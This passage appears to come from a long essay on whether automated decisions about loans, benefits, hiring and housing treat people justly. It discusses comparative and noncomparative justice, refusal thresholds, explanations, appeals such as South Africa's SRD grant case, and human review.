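Auditors also calculate noncomparative figures in order to compare groups. In the loan example, they would find that the bank refused 20% of the people in each group who would have repaid, and then check only whether the shares match. An auditor who thought 20% was too high for any group would be applying a noncomparative standard to the same data.

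The conclusion follows, but it does not show that a rule that passes the fairness tests has denied anyone what they were owed. A rule can also fail the tests without denying anyone what they were owed. Suppose a benefits office pays every valid claim and also pays some invalid ones, but only from men. It treats women worse than men, yet every woman gets what the law entitles her to.

Complaints often mix the two kinds of justice. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues in *Two Concepts of Discrimination* that American constitutional law does too. On one view, a law discriminates wrongly when it fails to treat people as equals, and on the other, when it fails to treat an individual as she is entitled to be treated. Kenneth Simons objected in *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice* that a complaint of discrimination is always about a difference in treatment. Hellman (2016) replied in *Defending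 Two Concepts of Discrimination* that he had confused the wording of a complaint with its basis. Someone may notice a wrong only because another person did better, even if she would have been wronged just the same as the only applicant.

We can separate the two complaints by imagining that the organisation treats the other person just as badly. If Goldman Sachs had cut the entrepreneur's Apple Card limit to match his wife's, she could no longer have complained of unequal treatment, but she could still have complained that her limit was too low for her finances. If the 160 people in the loan example who would have repaid have a complaint, it is of this second type.

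A wrongful refusal is unjust if it denies someone what she is due, but this principle is harder to apply to bank loans than to public benefits. A claimant who meets the legal conditions for a benefit is entitled to the money, so wrongly refusing her denies her what she is due, however careful the office was. Nobody is entitled to a private loan just because she would repay it. A lender does seem to owe applicants such things as reasonable care, relevant grounds and ordinary respect, but these concern how it decides rather than what it decides.

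The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* distinguishes what a person can expect under existing laws and practices from what she ought to get under better ones. The bank may have met all its obligations to the 160 under existing practice. Someone who thinks they should have got loans is arguing for a different practice, in which good evidence of reliability gives a person some claim to credit. That argument is stronger where people need credit to live normally, and where every lender relies on the same score.

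### Why people answer data with life stories

Refused people often respond to a score by explaining what happened to them. The sociologist Barbara Kiviat, in an article she discussed on a SAGE Sociology podcast (2023), connects this habit with noncomparative justice. An algorithm needs each person recorded as a row in a table with the same columns for everybody. Anyone who has the table can easily make comparisons, such as whether a bank approves women as often as men. But noncomparative justice concerns whether a person got what she deserved, which often depends on why something happened, what she intended and whether she could have done otherwise. She can include these things when she tells her story, but the table usually has no columns for them.

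Kiviat contrasts computer scientists' papers on fairness, which almost always define it as some kind of equality, with public debates about credit scores in the US. If judges sent every jaywalker to prison for ten years, she points out, the sentences would be fair by every measure in the papers. Lawmakers and consumer advocates also worry about inequality, but when they object to the information a score uses, they tell stories. A patient runs up a hospital bill while unconscious, and her insurer is slow to pay it. A retired person has a thin credit record because she spent decades avoiding debt. A poor family lets the heating bill slide in winter and means to catch up in spring. Each record is accurate, but the circumstances change how much it counts against the person. GH, the woman whose missed payments dated from an abusive relationship, made the same kind of argument.

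A lender can believe an applicant's story and still refuse the loan. Kiviat describes a long dispute over whether car insurers should use credit scores. One side thinks drivers who are likely to make claims should pay more, and the other thinks only those who have behaved irresponsibly should. The unconscious patient's story is relevant if responsibility matters, but if only the forecast matters, it is relevant only if it improves the forecast. A bank can reasonably base a loan decision on the forecast alone, but that is harder to defend when an employer or landlord uses the same score, because they use it partly as a character reference.

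Kiviat does not think stories are better than tables. A sympathetic account of each decision can hide the fact that an employer keeps making exceptions for the same kind of person. In a study she carried out with two colleagues, landlords who considered applicants one at a time were more willing, within limits, to forgive even serious-looking criminal records than landlords who used screening software, according to a review on Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss each other's work. Some landlords also made up excuses for people with student loans, supposing they hadn't found the right job yet. An applicant whose difficulties a landlord finds harder to imagine would presumably get less sympathy.

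### What it means to be treated as an individual

Applicants also commonly respond that the organisation should have judged them as individuals. In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) gives the example of an employer who hesitates to promote an ambitious woman because more women than men give up their careers to raise children. She has never considered doing this, and she protests, "Don't judge me by my group!" Binns suggests that a wish like hers for case-by-case judgement may motivate individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar treatment.

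Taken literally, her demand cannot be met. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has argued that all judgement of people relies on generalisation. An interviewer impressed by a well-prepared candidate relies on a belief about how well-prepared people usually turn out. Even a lender that looks only at an applicant's own record of repaying five loans expects her to repay the sixth because people with such records generally do. Hinsch agrees that everyone reasons this way, and compares it to expecting trouble from dogs after being attacked by several. Borrowers rarely complain about generalisation when a bank approves them, though the bank generalises just as much then.

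Philosophers have therefore looked for a definition of "treated as an individual" that allows generalisation. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that a decision-maker treats someone as an individual if it considers all the relevant information it can reasonably get, including statistics about groups. On this account, the woman in Hinsch's example has a good complaint if the employer considered only her sex. Her complaint is much weaker if the employer also studied her record and her sex still counted slightly against her.

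Benjamin Eidelson instead bases the idea on autonomy, a person's capacity to direct her own life. As *Beyond "Fairness"* (Sabera, 2025) explains, he requires the decision-maker both to treat a person's past choices as her own and to recognise that she can reflect and choose differently in future. He allows statistics that draw on relevant facts about a person's choices and leave room for her to change. He doesn't expect anyone to go to unreasonable lengths for evidence.

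Sabera concludes that courts should never punish people on the strength of a prediction. Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, similarly worries that reoffending scores, which can rise because a person suffered parental neglect or domestic violence, may treat people as predestined to commit crimes. Renée Jorgensen thinks that being treated as an individual does not protect any special interest. On her view, treating people as individuals requires only that the state can justify its procedures to the people subject to them. To do so, it must use factors they can control, let the public examine those factors, and impose extra burdens only where these people benefit enough in return. Sabera replies that control is hard to establish. The COMPAS questionnaire asks about friends and about feeling discouraged, which seem to be within a person's control but depend heavily on where she grew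 up.

Suppose a bank that requires a score of 90% refuses an applicant who scores 85%, although most people with that score would repay. She might complain that the bank judged her by what other people did. Schauer's reply answers this complaint, because a loan officer who interviewed her would also have compared her with past borrowers. It doesn't answer the complaint that the bank expected her to repay and refused her anyway. The generalisation was in her favour, and the bank refused her because of its threshold, which reflects how much risk it will take and whose losses it counts.

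On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, the refused applicant's complaint depends on what else the bank could reasonably have found out. In the earlier example, learning more about 200 such applicants earned the bank as much as it makes on 50 good loans. A check that cost less per applicant than a quarter of the profit on a good loan would therefore have paid for itself, and a bank that skipped it would have little excuse. She could hardly insist on a check that cost more than the whole profit, at least for a small loan.

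On Eidelson's account, whether her sense of injustice is justified depends on what lowered her score to 85%. The bank has judged her by her own choices if the cause was two payments she forgot, but not if it was that her neighbours often default, even if the two scores are equally accurate. Neither account guarantees her the right decision, because a bank could study her file thoroughly, consider only her own choices, accept that she may have changed, and still refuse her when she would have repaid.

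### When resentment fits a refusal

The philosopher P. F. Strawson explained resentment as a response to someone's failure to show the goodwill we expect of each other. Babic and Johnson King (2023) build a theory of fairness on this idea in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*. They argue that a decision's fairness depends on how much the decision-maker cares about one group relative to another, not on the outcomes for each group. The decision-maker's attitudes to wrongly accepting people and wrongly refusing them determine its threshold, so different thresholds for different groups reveal different degrees of concern.

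The threshold formula shows how this works. If L is the lender's loss from a default, G its gain from a repaid loan and H the weight it gives to the harm of a wrongful refusal, the threshold t is L/(L + G + H). Solving for H gives

H = L(1 − t)/t − G

If a bank loses nine times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, requiring a 90% chance of repayment implies that it gives no weight to the harm of refusing someone who would have repaid. Requiring 80% implies that it values that harm at 1.25 times the profit on a good loan. A bank that required 90% from women and 80% from men would be acting as if wrongly refusing a man did that much harm and wrongly refusing a woman did none.

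This inference works only if the bank gains and loses the same amounts on loans to both groups, because otherwise the thresholds could differ for purely financial reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King also treat a difference in the ratio between the two kinds of error as initial evidence of unfairness. This evidence is weaker, because the ratio also depends on the groups' base rates. In the loan example, the bank had the same concern for both groups and used correct scores and a single threshold, but it made 60 wrongful approvals and 160 wrongful refusals in the first group, and 50 and 200 in the second.

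Their theory is also comparative, so a bank that sets a threshold of 90% for everyone treats all groups fairly, even if it has no concern for any of them. Strawson's starting point suggests a further complaint, because each of us expects some goodwill for our own sake, and learning that the bank is equally indifferent to everyone is little comfort. An applicant with a score of 85% can reasonably resent the refusal to the extent that the bank gave no weight to how it would affect her.

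How much weight a refused applicant can expect an institution to give her interests depends on their relationship. Customers don't usually expect a business to put their interests alongside its own, and a bank that refuses a holiday loan may owe the applicant little more than honesty and politeness. It may owe her more if she applies for a mortgage, which matters much more to her. A benefits office exists to meet people's needs, so claimants would have good reason to resent it if it gave no weight to the harm of a wrongful refusal.

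On this view, resentment can be justified even when a decision is correct, and unjustified when it is mistaken. The official who answered a Dutch mother with "from our tax cents?" would have shown her contempt even if she had owed the money. A lender might set a generous threshold, examine an application carefully and still refuse someone who would have repaid. That applicant has reason to be frustrated, but it is hard to see whom she should resent.

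Resentment can also be justified when the person expresses it badly. *Unreasonable Resentments* (2010) criticises philosophers for concentrating on resentments that express a recognisable moral claim, and argues that there is good reason to examine the logic of other resentments too. Anyone who stopped listening to the Apple Card entrepreneur once his allegation of sex discrimination failed would have missed his better-founded complaints.

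### When high risk is itself the result of injustice

A refusal may be accurate and free of ill will and still be part of an injustice. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, describe a mortgage lender whose model predicts defaults reliably and treats everyone with the same credit risk alike. Applicant A is a single mother with gaps in her career because she couldn't find affordable childcare. B and C are a couple in a district where lenders once refused mortgages because of residents' race. The district still has underfunded schools and a polluting road. D has none of these disadvantages but has the same credit risk, so the lender refuses all four.

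Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think the procedure is unjust as well as the result. Treating like cases alike requires a view of what makes cases alike, and this lender considers only risk. The same unjust conditions produce both the features the model uses, such as a postcode or a gap in employment, and the risk it predicts. The model can therefore be very accurate while leaving out the reason for A's position. Removing race and sex from its inputs would not help much, because other features carry the same information. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach want users of such models to consider this background, be slow to believe uncertain outputs, and look for more information when in doubt.

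A complains that the lender treated her the same as someone in a very different position. The usual fairness criteria miss this comparative complaint because they class people with the same risk as alike. Group statistics therefore leave out some comparative justice as well as noncomparative justice.

It is less clear what the bank should do. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach say that a view sensitive to injustice would favour treating A, B and C differently from D, though they add that changing laws or institutions may often be better than changing an algorithm. The bank has not misjudged A, because her high risk is real, and she could lose the home if it lent to her on the same terms. Cheaper childcare would lower her risk, but a bank can't provide it. Most of her complaint is therefore against the institutions responsible for childcare and pay, though the bank should still avoid making her position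 worse than it has to.

Hinsch would agree that A may have a complaint of justice, but he would not call the procedure unfair. He considers a scoring procedure non-discriminatory if its predictions are equally reliable for every demographic group. He asks separately whether it puts a disproportionate burden on individuals and whether it contributes to an unjust distribution in society. This separation keeps the statistical test simple, but lenders may run only that test and ignore the other two questions.

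### What people could reasonably endorse

The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham propose a test that covers both kinds of justice. On their view, an organisation may subject people to a decision system only if principles that each of them could reasonably endorse would allow it. They draw on Immanuel Kant, John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, who in different ways held that we respect people by treating them on terms that they could accept as fair. Rubel and colleagues list four considerations:

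- reliability, or how consistently accurate the system is
- responsibility, or whether it judges people on things that they can and should answer for
- stakes, or how much the decision affects them
- relative burden, or whether it weighs unjustifiably on some people more than others

Only the last of these is comparative. Their main example is IMPACT, a system that Washington, DC introduced to find ineffective teachers in its public schools. Much of a teacher's score came from a model designed to isolate her effect on pupils' annual test results. The schools dismissed roughly the lowest-scoring 2% of teachers in 2010 and 5% in 2011.

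IMPACT did badly on all four counts. According to the American Statistical Association, teachers account for only about 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores in studies, and estimates of an individual teacher's effect have large errors. Many pupils were hungry, ill or homeless, so teachers' scores reflected conditions they didn't control. Teachers could lose their jobs, and the burden probably fell most heavily on schools in the poorest areas, where minority teachers tended to work. Evaluators asked to film the lessons of one fourth-grade teacher, Alyson Perschke, as a model, but in the same year her pupils' test results pulled her overall rating down to average.

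Rubel and colleagues point out that even if IMPACT's errors had been spread evenly among teachers, the system would have been no less objectionable to a good teacher who lost her job. Houston's school district, which used a similar system, refused to correct known errors affecting individual teachers, partly because doing so would have changed other teachers' scores.

Comparisons between people still matter alongside the four considerations. Rubel and colleagues imagine a tool that wrongly labels Black defendants high-risk twice as often as white defendants, and another that wrongly labels both groups high-risk at the higher rate. The second tool is worse for white defendants and no better for Black defendants, yet the first is objectionable in a way the second is not. This supports the view that people have both comparative and noncomparative claims, and that neither kind can replace the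 other.

The test gives a less definite answer about the applicant with a score of 85%. Her score may be reliable, but most people refused at that score would have repaid. For a small loan, she could probably endorse a strict threshold, since she might also be a saver or a borrower who would otherwise pay for other people's defaults. A strict threshold is much harder to endorse if the loan is for a home and all lenders use the same score. Scanlon's approach compares individuals' burdens instead of adding them up. Her loss would be large, while a lower threshold might cost each of thousands of shareholders and customers only a little. But some people with her score would default if they got the loan and lose their homes, which is a burden at least as heavy as hers.

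The test therefore depends heavily on the word "reasonably", and two sensible people could disagree about the same threshold. It is more useful for ruling out systems like IMPACT than for choosing between thresholds of 80% and 90%. Rubel and colleagues present their criteria as necessary but not sufficient for using a system.

### Whether fairness statistics are the wrong frame

Researchers have put much effort into comparing groups, which may seem odd if reliability, responsibility and stakes matter so much. Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that this effort was largely a mistake. He reasons that an algorithm is only one part of an organisation that makes decisions, and that its statistical properties by themselves show little about whether people get justice.

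Narayanan argues that if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, there would still be a serious question about whether the state may lock someone up for what she might do. Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent researchers test whether its product predicts job performance. Even if such a product treated all groups equally, he writes, it would demean candidates by making them perform for a robot.

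Employers use automated hiring tools mostly for jobs in shops and call centres, so the indignity falls mainly on people with low incomes. An audit of a single system can't reveal this. Narayanan thinks the software distracts employers from the fact that they don't know how to choose good staff, and that removing its bias is therefore "a bandage for a bandage".

He wants researchers to study the whole system of decisions, including the values behind it. One example, relevant to setting thresholds, is a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail does so much harm that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify jailing them. A similar survey could help a lender or a benefits office decide how much weight to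 give a wrongful refusal.

Narayanan still considers unequal error rates between groups a meaningful sign that a system may be discriminating, but thinks organisations should use such measures to diagnose problems, never as constraints to satisfy. He also credits campaigners for algorithmic fairness with successes. After public scrutiny, for example, British police changed a tool that had flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods.

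Statistics can reveal injustices that are invisible in a single case. A Dutch parent could suspect that her surname had counted against her, but only a comparison of many files could prove it. Statistics also include people who never complain, and they can expose unfair treatment even when an organisation has a plausible explanation for each decision.

One of Narayanan's own examples also supports this defence. When judges in Kentucky began using risk scores, white defendants benefited more than Black ones. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges elsewhere, not because of the scores. Within each county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release. The finding comes from comparing groups by the judges' decisions instead of the algorithm's scores. His argument is therefore strong against auditing a model on its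 own, but much weaker against comparing what finally happens to people.

However, the defenders disagree about which comparison matters. The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks fairness requires calibration, because otherwise the same score would mean different things for different people. Lily Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups, and that only a perfectly accurate score could be calibrated for all of them. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* that we don't consider ordinary hiring unfairly biased just because it is uncalibrated, and that we should judge algorithms the same way. These disagreements matter less if the statistics are warning signs, since an investigator can look at several of them without deciding which one defines fairness.

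### Disappointment, wrongs and unlucky errors

A wrongful refusal, in the statistical sense of refusing someone who would have repaid or who qualified, does not always wrong the person. Nor does a correct refusal always leave her without a complaint. Two questions are involved, whether the result was right and whether the organisation decided in an acceptable way:

| | The organisation took reasonable care and gave her interests proper weight | The organisation was careless, contemptuous or indifferent |
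|---|---|---|
| She would have defaulted or did not qualify | disappointment, but no complaint | a complaint about her treatment, though not about the result |
| She would have repaid or did qualify | an unlucky error | a complaint about both |

Someone who is refused a loan often can't tell whether she would have repaid it, and neither can the bank. But it is possible to find out whether the bank made its decision properly by looking at what information it used, what it ignored and how it chose its threshold. Two applicants with identical records therefore have the same complaint about the bank's conduct, even if only one of them would have repaid. In benefits cases, a recheck can usually also establish whether the claimant was entitled to the money.

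If a bank refuses someone with a score of 20% who would have repaid, it expected her to default and was unlucky. When it refuses the applicant with a score of 85%, it expects her to repay, but turns down everyone with her score to avoid the few who would default. This can be reasonable, but the bank can't excuse it as bad luck, and it owes her a justification for the threshold itself.

For errors that really are unlucky, the encyclopedia entry on justice distinguishes losses caused by wrongdoing from accidental ones. If Bill steals Alice's computer, he must return or replace it. If she loses it in a boating accident, nobody has wronged her, though an insurance scheme might owe her a new one. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who causes a loss without being at fault must also compensate for it.

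If a benefits office refuses a qualified claimant after an honest and careful check, it still owes her the full amount from the date her payments should have started, because she was entitled to the money all along. A bank that refuses a loan hasn't taken anything that belonged to the applicant, so it doesn't owe her the loan or compensation. But its caution protects its profits and keeps down the interest that other borrowers pay, and she bears part of the cost. The bank therefore has reason to keep her loss as small as it can, for example by making sure the refusal doesn't count against her with other lenders, reconsidering if her circumstances change, and not implying that she is dishonest.

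People whom an office investigates for fraud and then clears have a stronger claim. The office intruded on them for the benefit of all taxpayers, much as a court calls citizens to serve on a jury. Many countries pay jurors for their time, and it would be reasonable to pay these people for the days they spent proving they had done nothing wrong, and to remove the suspicion from their files.

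## What explanations, appeals and human review change

People who are turned down seldom get compensation or a lower threshold, but they can usually hope for an explanation, an appeal or a review by a member of staff. Any of these might lead the organisation to correct a wrongful refusal, or might only make the refusal easier to bear. Most experiments can't distinguish these effects because they measure fairness ratings, which can rise even when every decision stays the same.

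### Four ways to explain a refusal

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared four kinds of explanation that an organisation could give for the output of almost any model. In one of their invented cases, an insurer refuses its cheapest rate to a driver called Sarah. A sensor in her car has recorded that she drives 800 miles a month, does a fifth of her driving at night and speeds about once every two months. Depending on the kind of explanation, Sarah learns different things:

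| Kind of explanation | What Sarah learns |
|---|---|
| Input influence | which facts raised or lowered her predicted risk, and how strongly |
| Sensitivity | that she would have qualified with at most 10% of her driving at night, or at most 700 miles a month |
| Case-based | that Claire, a past customer with a similar record, had an accident the following year |
| Demographic | what share of various groups qualified, such as 29% of female drivers |

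The researchers first asked 19 people in a small British city to think aloud about 15 cases each. The cases concerned loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts, and all ended badly for the person involved. Some participants objected to prediction itself, including the one whose complaint gave the paper its title. Case-based explanations prompted this objection because they mention one other person. A participant pointed out that Joel's poor performance did not mean Jing would perform badly too.

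Demographic explanations give the kind of figures that a fairness audit compares, but they were of little use to people considering one individual's case. When told that 1.5% of women had had their accounts frozen, one participant said, "That gives you nothing". Sensitivity explanations did better. One participant thought a lender was right to reject a man whose income was too low and to tell him how much more he needed. Another found such exact cut-offs "mean" because she couldn't see why they had been set at those levels.

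Binns and colleagues then ran two online experiments. In the first, 325 people each rated 12 cases, seeing either the same kind of explanation every time or none. The kind of explanation made little difference to how fair, deserved or understandable they found the decisions. In the second, 65 other people saw the same refusal explained in four ways, as if by four different lenders or insurers. This time the kind of explanation did matter, and case-based explanations were rated worst, consistently below sensitivity explanations.

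The first experiment is closer to real life, because most refused applicants get one letter from one lender, and it gives organisations little reason to expect much from changing the format of an explanation. The facts about each person were the same whatever the explanation, and Binns and colleagues suggest that people may have firm views about which facts should count. People's ratings also showed that understanding a refusal is different from accepting it. Whether they thought the outcome was deserved correlated closely with how fair they found the process (0.69, where 1 is a perfect match) and much less with how well they understood the process (0.36).

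Explanations also have limits when a decision looks plainly wrong. Almost everybody in the interviews thought it very unfair for an airline to pick passengers to remove from an overbooked flight, so the researchers dropped those cases from the online experiments. However, all the cases and explanations were invented. A company's real explanations might be less accurate, and participants would have had no way to notice.

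### Advice on how to get approved

Researchers now usually call sensitivity explanations counterfactual explanations. They have the form "you would have been approved if ..." and are meant to give an applicant recourse, the ability to get a different decision by acting on the advice. To produce one, the lender's software changes one or more facts in her record, reruns the model and looks for the smallest change that takes her score past the threshold. Somebody has to decide which changes are possible, since an applicant can't become younger, and how to compare paying off £2,000 with staying two more years in a job.

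Suppose the bank with a threshold of 70% refuses an applicant who scores 65%, and tells her that she would have got the loan if her debts had been £2,000 lower. This is more useful than learning that her credit was insufficient, but it doesn't correct a mistake. If she would have repaid anyway, the bank was wrong about her, and she still has to reduce her debts by £2,000 to get the loan.

Applicants may also be unable to follow the advice. Sarah could perhaps cut her driving to 700 miles a month, but a nurse on night shifts can't halve the driving she does after dark. Participants in the interviews tended to accept a refusal if the person had a reasonable alternative, and to call it undeserved if the suggested change was unrealistic or outside the person's control. An applicant with a score of 65% will often need to change only one thing, while someone with a score of 30% may get a list that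 takes years to work through. Yet in the loan example, 30 of the 100 people with that lower score would have repaid. The Apple Card programme gave refused applicants a list of steps, and about 7% of those who joined had got a card by March 2021. Some of the others were probably still working through their lists.

The model may also change before she has finished paying off the debt. Banks retrain their models on new data, and small changes in the data can greatly change people's results, as they did in the study of university admissions. Suppose the applicant pays off exactly £2,000, which would have given her the 70% score she needed under the old model. If the new model is as likely to score her lower as higher, she has about an even chance of a second refusal.

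The bank could advise her to aim higher. If retraining typically moves a score by about 3 points (one standard deviation), an applicant who aims for 75% has about a 95% chance of clearing the threshold afterwards. But she would then have to pay off more debt to protect herself from changes the bank makes. The bank could instead promise to honour its advice for, say, a year. The cost of keeping that promise seems small. If the new model gave her 67%, lending to her would cost the bank, on average, a tenth of its profit on one good loan.

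Some advice raises applicants' scores without making them more likely to repay. Suppose closing an unused credit card lifts 100 applicants from 65% to 72% without changing their finances. The bank lends to all of them, 65 repay, and overall it loses about as much as it earns on 17 good loans. When the bank next retrains the model, people with this kind of record will get lower scores, and the advice will stop working. One of the interviewed participants worried about this kind of gaming. A lender can reduce the problem by recommending only changes that make repayment easier, such as having less debt, but these are usually the hardest to make.

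### Reasons from public offices

Public bodies often have to give reasons for their decisions. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested how those reasons affect fairness ratings. They showed 4,250 people in Germany three invented decisions, about an asylum seeker who wanted to move to a centre near his sister, a mother who wanted a place at a bilingual daycare centre within walking distance, and a student applying for a master's degree. Half of the participants saw letters signed by an official, and the others read that the decision was fully automated.

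The outcome was the same in every version, but the reasons differed. The mother's letter might contain no reason at all, or only a statement that the office allocates places under the "applicable regulations". It might set out the general criteria. Or it might add a reason specific to her, either that the centres she had chosen were full or that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away. Averaged over the three decisions, the reasons raised fairness ratings on a seven-point scale by these amounts:

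| What the letter contained | Signed by an official | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" only | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Criteria and what would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Criteria and the reason in this case | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Individual reasons worked best, and they helped automated decisions more than human ones. People preferred the human official in every version, but the gap shrank from more than half a point without a reason to about a fifth of a point with an individual one. In the daycare case they preferred the direct reason to the counterfactual, perhaps because the counterfactual made it sound as if the mother had caused her own refusal by wanting a place she could walk to.

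The first row is more worrying. The words "applicable regulations" raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points, although the mother learns nothing from them, since a public office has to follow the regulations anyway. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, replacing biased error rates with nearly equal ones raised ratings by 0.40, also on a seven-point scale. The two studies asked different people different questions, so the comparison is rough, but an office that cared only about its ratings might conclude that adding an uninformative sentence works as well as making its model fair and costs much less.

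None of the decisions in Henning and Langenbach's letters was clearly unfair, so the experiment doesn't show that reasons can make people accept a rule they know to be unjust. The closest evidence for that comes from the Swiss experiment on biased lending, where people who read an explanation of why the software discriminated were less angry about it.

Individual reasons can also help correct mistakes, if they are true. The mother can phone the daycare centres and ask whether they were full, but she has no way to check "applicable regulations". This suggests judging refusal letters by how many wrongly refused people they lead to appeal, rather than by their ratings, even if the better letters leave people angrier. In the earlier example of a benefits office that wrongly refused 3,000 people, clearer letters raised the number who got their money through an appeal from 300 to 1,800.

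### Appeals that repeat the first decision

An appeal corrects a mistake only if whoever hears it can learn something that the first decision missed. South Africa's government has been in court over a system in which this was impossible. The Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020, now pays R370 a month (about $23) to working-age adults who can't support themselves. From April 2022 people could apply only online, and the agency that runs it checked their income automatically against bank accounts and government databases. If the two sources disagreed, the agency used the bank check.

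According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money held for someone else. Suppose a woman's sister sends her R700 to buy school shoes and a uniform for a nephew. The income limit is R624 a month, so the system refuses the grant. She appeals, also online. The regulations don't let her submit new evidence, such as a message from her sister, and the appeal runs the same kind of check on the same R700.

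Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the rules with sworn statements from 79 applicants. The government conceded in court that an appeal could consider nothing beyond the application form. Judge Twala ruled for the campaigners in January 2025. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), he wrote that the appeal process was too narrow, and that it should allow new evidence and decide each case afresh. According to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026), he found the online-only applications, the bank and database checks, and the appeals that repeated those checks unlawful and unconstitutional.

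*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the campaigners later told the appeal court that database checks wrongly excluded people at a rate of 33% and that 99% of appeals failed. If a third of refusals were wrong, and wrongly refused people were as likely to appeal as others, about 33 of every 100 appeals should have succeeded, but only one did. The figures come from one side of a lawsuit and may not cover the same people, but even a much lower error rate would be hard to reconcile with a success rate of 1%.

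The number of approved applications also fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. The new rules cut the income limit to R350 at the same time, so many people no longer qualified, and the drop doesn't measure how many refusals were mistaken. The government later raised the limit again. The drop still shows how much can depend on a rule that applicants have no effective way to challenge.

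The judge ordered the government to accept applications in person, and to raise the grant and the income limit over time. The government appealed. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not given judgment by 25 November.

Appeals can do less for borrowers. If a bank has recorded someone else's missed payment on an applicant's file, an appeal can remove it. But the records of the 160 people wrongly refused in the loan example might all be correct. The bank's mistake was in its forecast, and they can't prove that they would have repaid. An appeal can help them only if they know something relevant that the bank didn't, such as the reason for an old default, and the bank is willing to consider it.

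### How much the human has to do

Many people who complain about automated decisions want a human to be involved. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked how much involvement it takes to satisfy them. They described three public decisions to 1,598 American Mechanical Turk workers: where to send police patrols, which pupils to admit to a school, and where to settle refugees so that they find work. Each participant read about one of four procedures and rated its fairness from one to seven, without knowing how any case turned out:

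| Procedure | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The official always analyses the case alongside the computer | 5.20 |
| The official decides without a computer | 4.89 |
| The official usually relies on the computer and only sometimes analyses the case | 4.84 |
| The computer decides and nobody can overrule it | 4.64 |

People liked the combination of computer and official best, partly because they expected it to be the most accurate. Their lower opinion of the computer alone had little to do with accuracy, since they expected it to be about as accurate as an official alone. The differences were modest, and all four procedures scored above the middle of the scale.

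An official who usually follows the computer will leave most of its mistakes in place. Yet participants rated this procedure about the same as one in which an official did all the work, even though they had read that the official usually agreed with the computer. An organisation could therefore gain most of the benefit in its ratings by adding an official who rarely overrules the computer. Real applicants are less likely than the participants to know how rarely that happens.

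Whether a review corrects anything depends on what the reviewer can find out. In the loan example, 130 of the 200 people with a score of 65% would repay, but a reviewer who has only the information the model used cannot tell them from the other 70. If she approves half of the 200 on instinct, and her instinct is no better than the model, her choices are effectively random.

To do better, she would need more information, which she could get by phoning applicants, for example. As with the 200 applicants who scored 85%, this can turn some wrongful refusals into loans and still earn the bank money, but only if each call costs less than it brings in. For a small loan, that may mean spending no more than a few pounds on a call, which helps explain why a lender might prefer a reviewer who doesn't phone anyone.

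An organisation could check whether its reviewers make a difference by counting how often they change a decision. A rate near zero might mean that the model is nearly always right or that the reviewers accept its decisions even when they are wrong. A benefits office could find out which by rechecking a random sample of refusals.

### Who gets the exceptions

A human can also forgive a bad record because of the story behind it. The landlords studied by Barbara Kiviat, Sara Sternberg Greene and Hesu Yoon did this routinely, partly because an empty flat brings in no rent. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, the researchers interviewed 88 people involved in letting decisions in Durham, North Carolina, and San Jose, California. Some considered each applicant separately, while others, mostly larger landlords, used screening software with fixed rules.

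Both kinds of landlord overlooked a problem if they thought that the applicant was not to blame, that she had changed, or that the problem had nothing to do with being a tenant. A small landlord could phone and ask why someone had missed a payment. A large one had to write exceptions into the rules in advance, in Kiviat's words, for "one category of person at a time". Large landlords often made exceptions for medical debt, and for foreclosures after the 2008 financial crisis, once people widely blamed those foreclosures on predatory lenders.

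The software therefore moves discretion to an earlier meeting, which the applicant doesn't attend. The people at that meeting make exceptions for misfortunes they have heard of, and according to Jotwell, screening executives may know only a narrow range of other people's lives. They can also only make exceptions for differences that show up in the data. Landlords who used fixed rules would not make an exception for tenants who had been evicted through no fault of their own, because it would also have let in the worst tenants.

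GH missed payments during an abusive relationship. A landlord of this kind would probably make no exception for her, because her record has no category for the reason. A landlord who phoned her might well have rented her a flat, or might have found her story hard to believe.

A written exception applies to everyone in its category, and an auditor can check whether the exceptions favour one race or class. An exception made over the phone can help people whose misfortunes are unusual, but it depends on who takes the call. A landlord could combine the two approaches by fixing the common exceptions in advance and letting anyone else explain their circumstances to a person who records the reasons for each decision. The records would later show whose explanations had succeeded.

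The interviews show how landlords describe their decisions, not whom they accepted or whether the forgiven tenants paid their rent. So it is uncertain how many of these exceptions corrected a mistake and how many were simply generous, but an exception does get the applicant a flat, which a better-worded refusal letter does not.

### What the law guarantees when groups fare equally

Discrimination law offers little to a person refused under a rule that treats all groups alike. Several other laws give individuals rights they can use without having to show a gap between groups.

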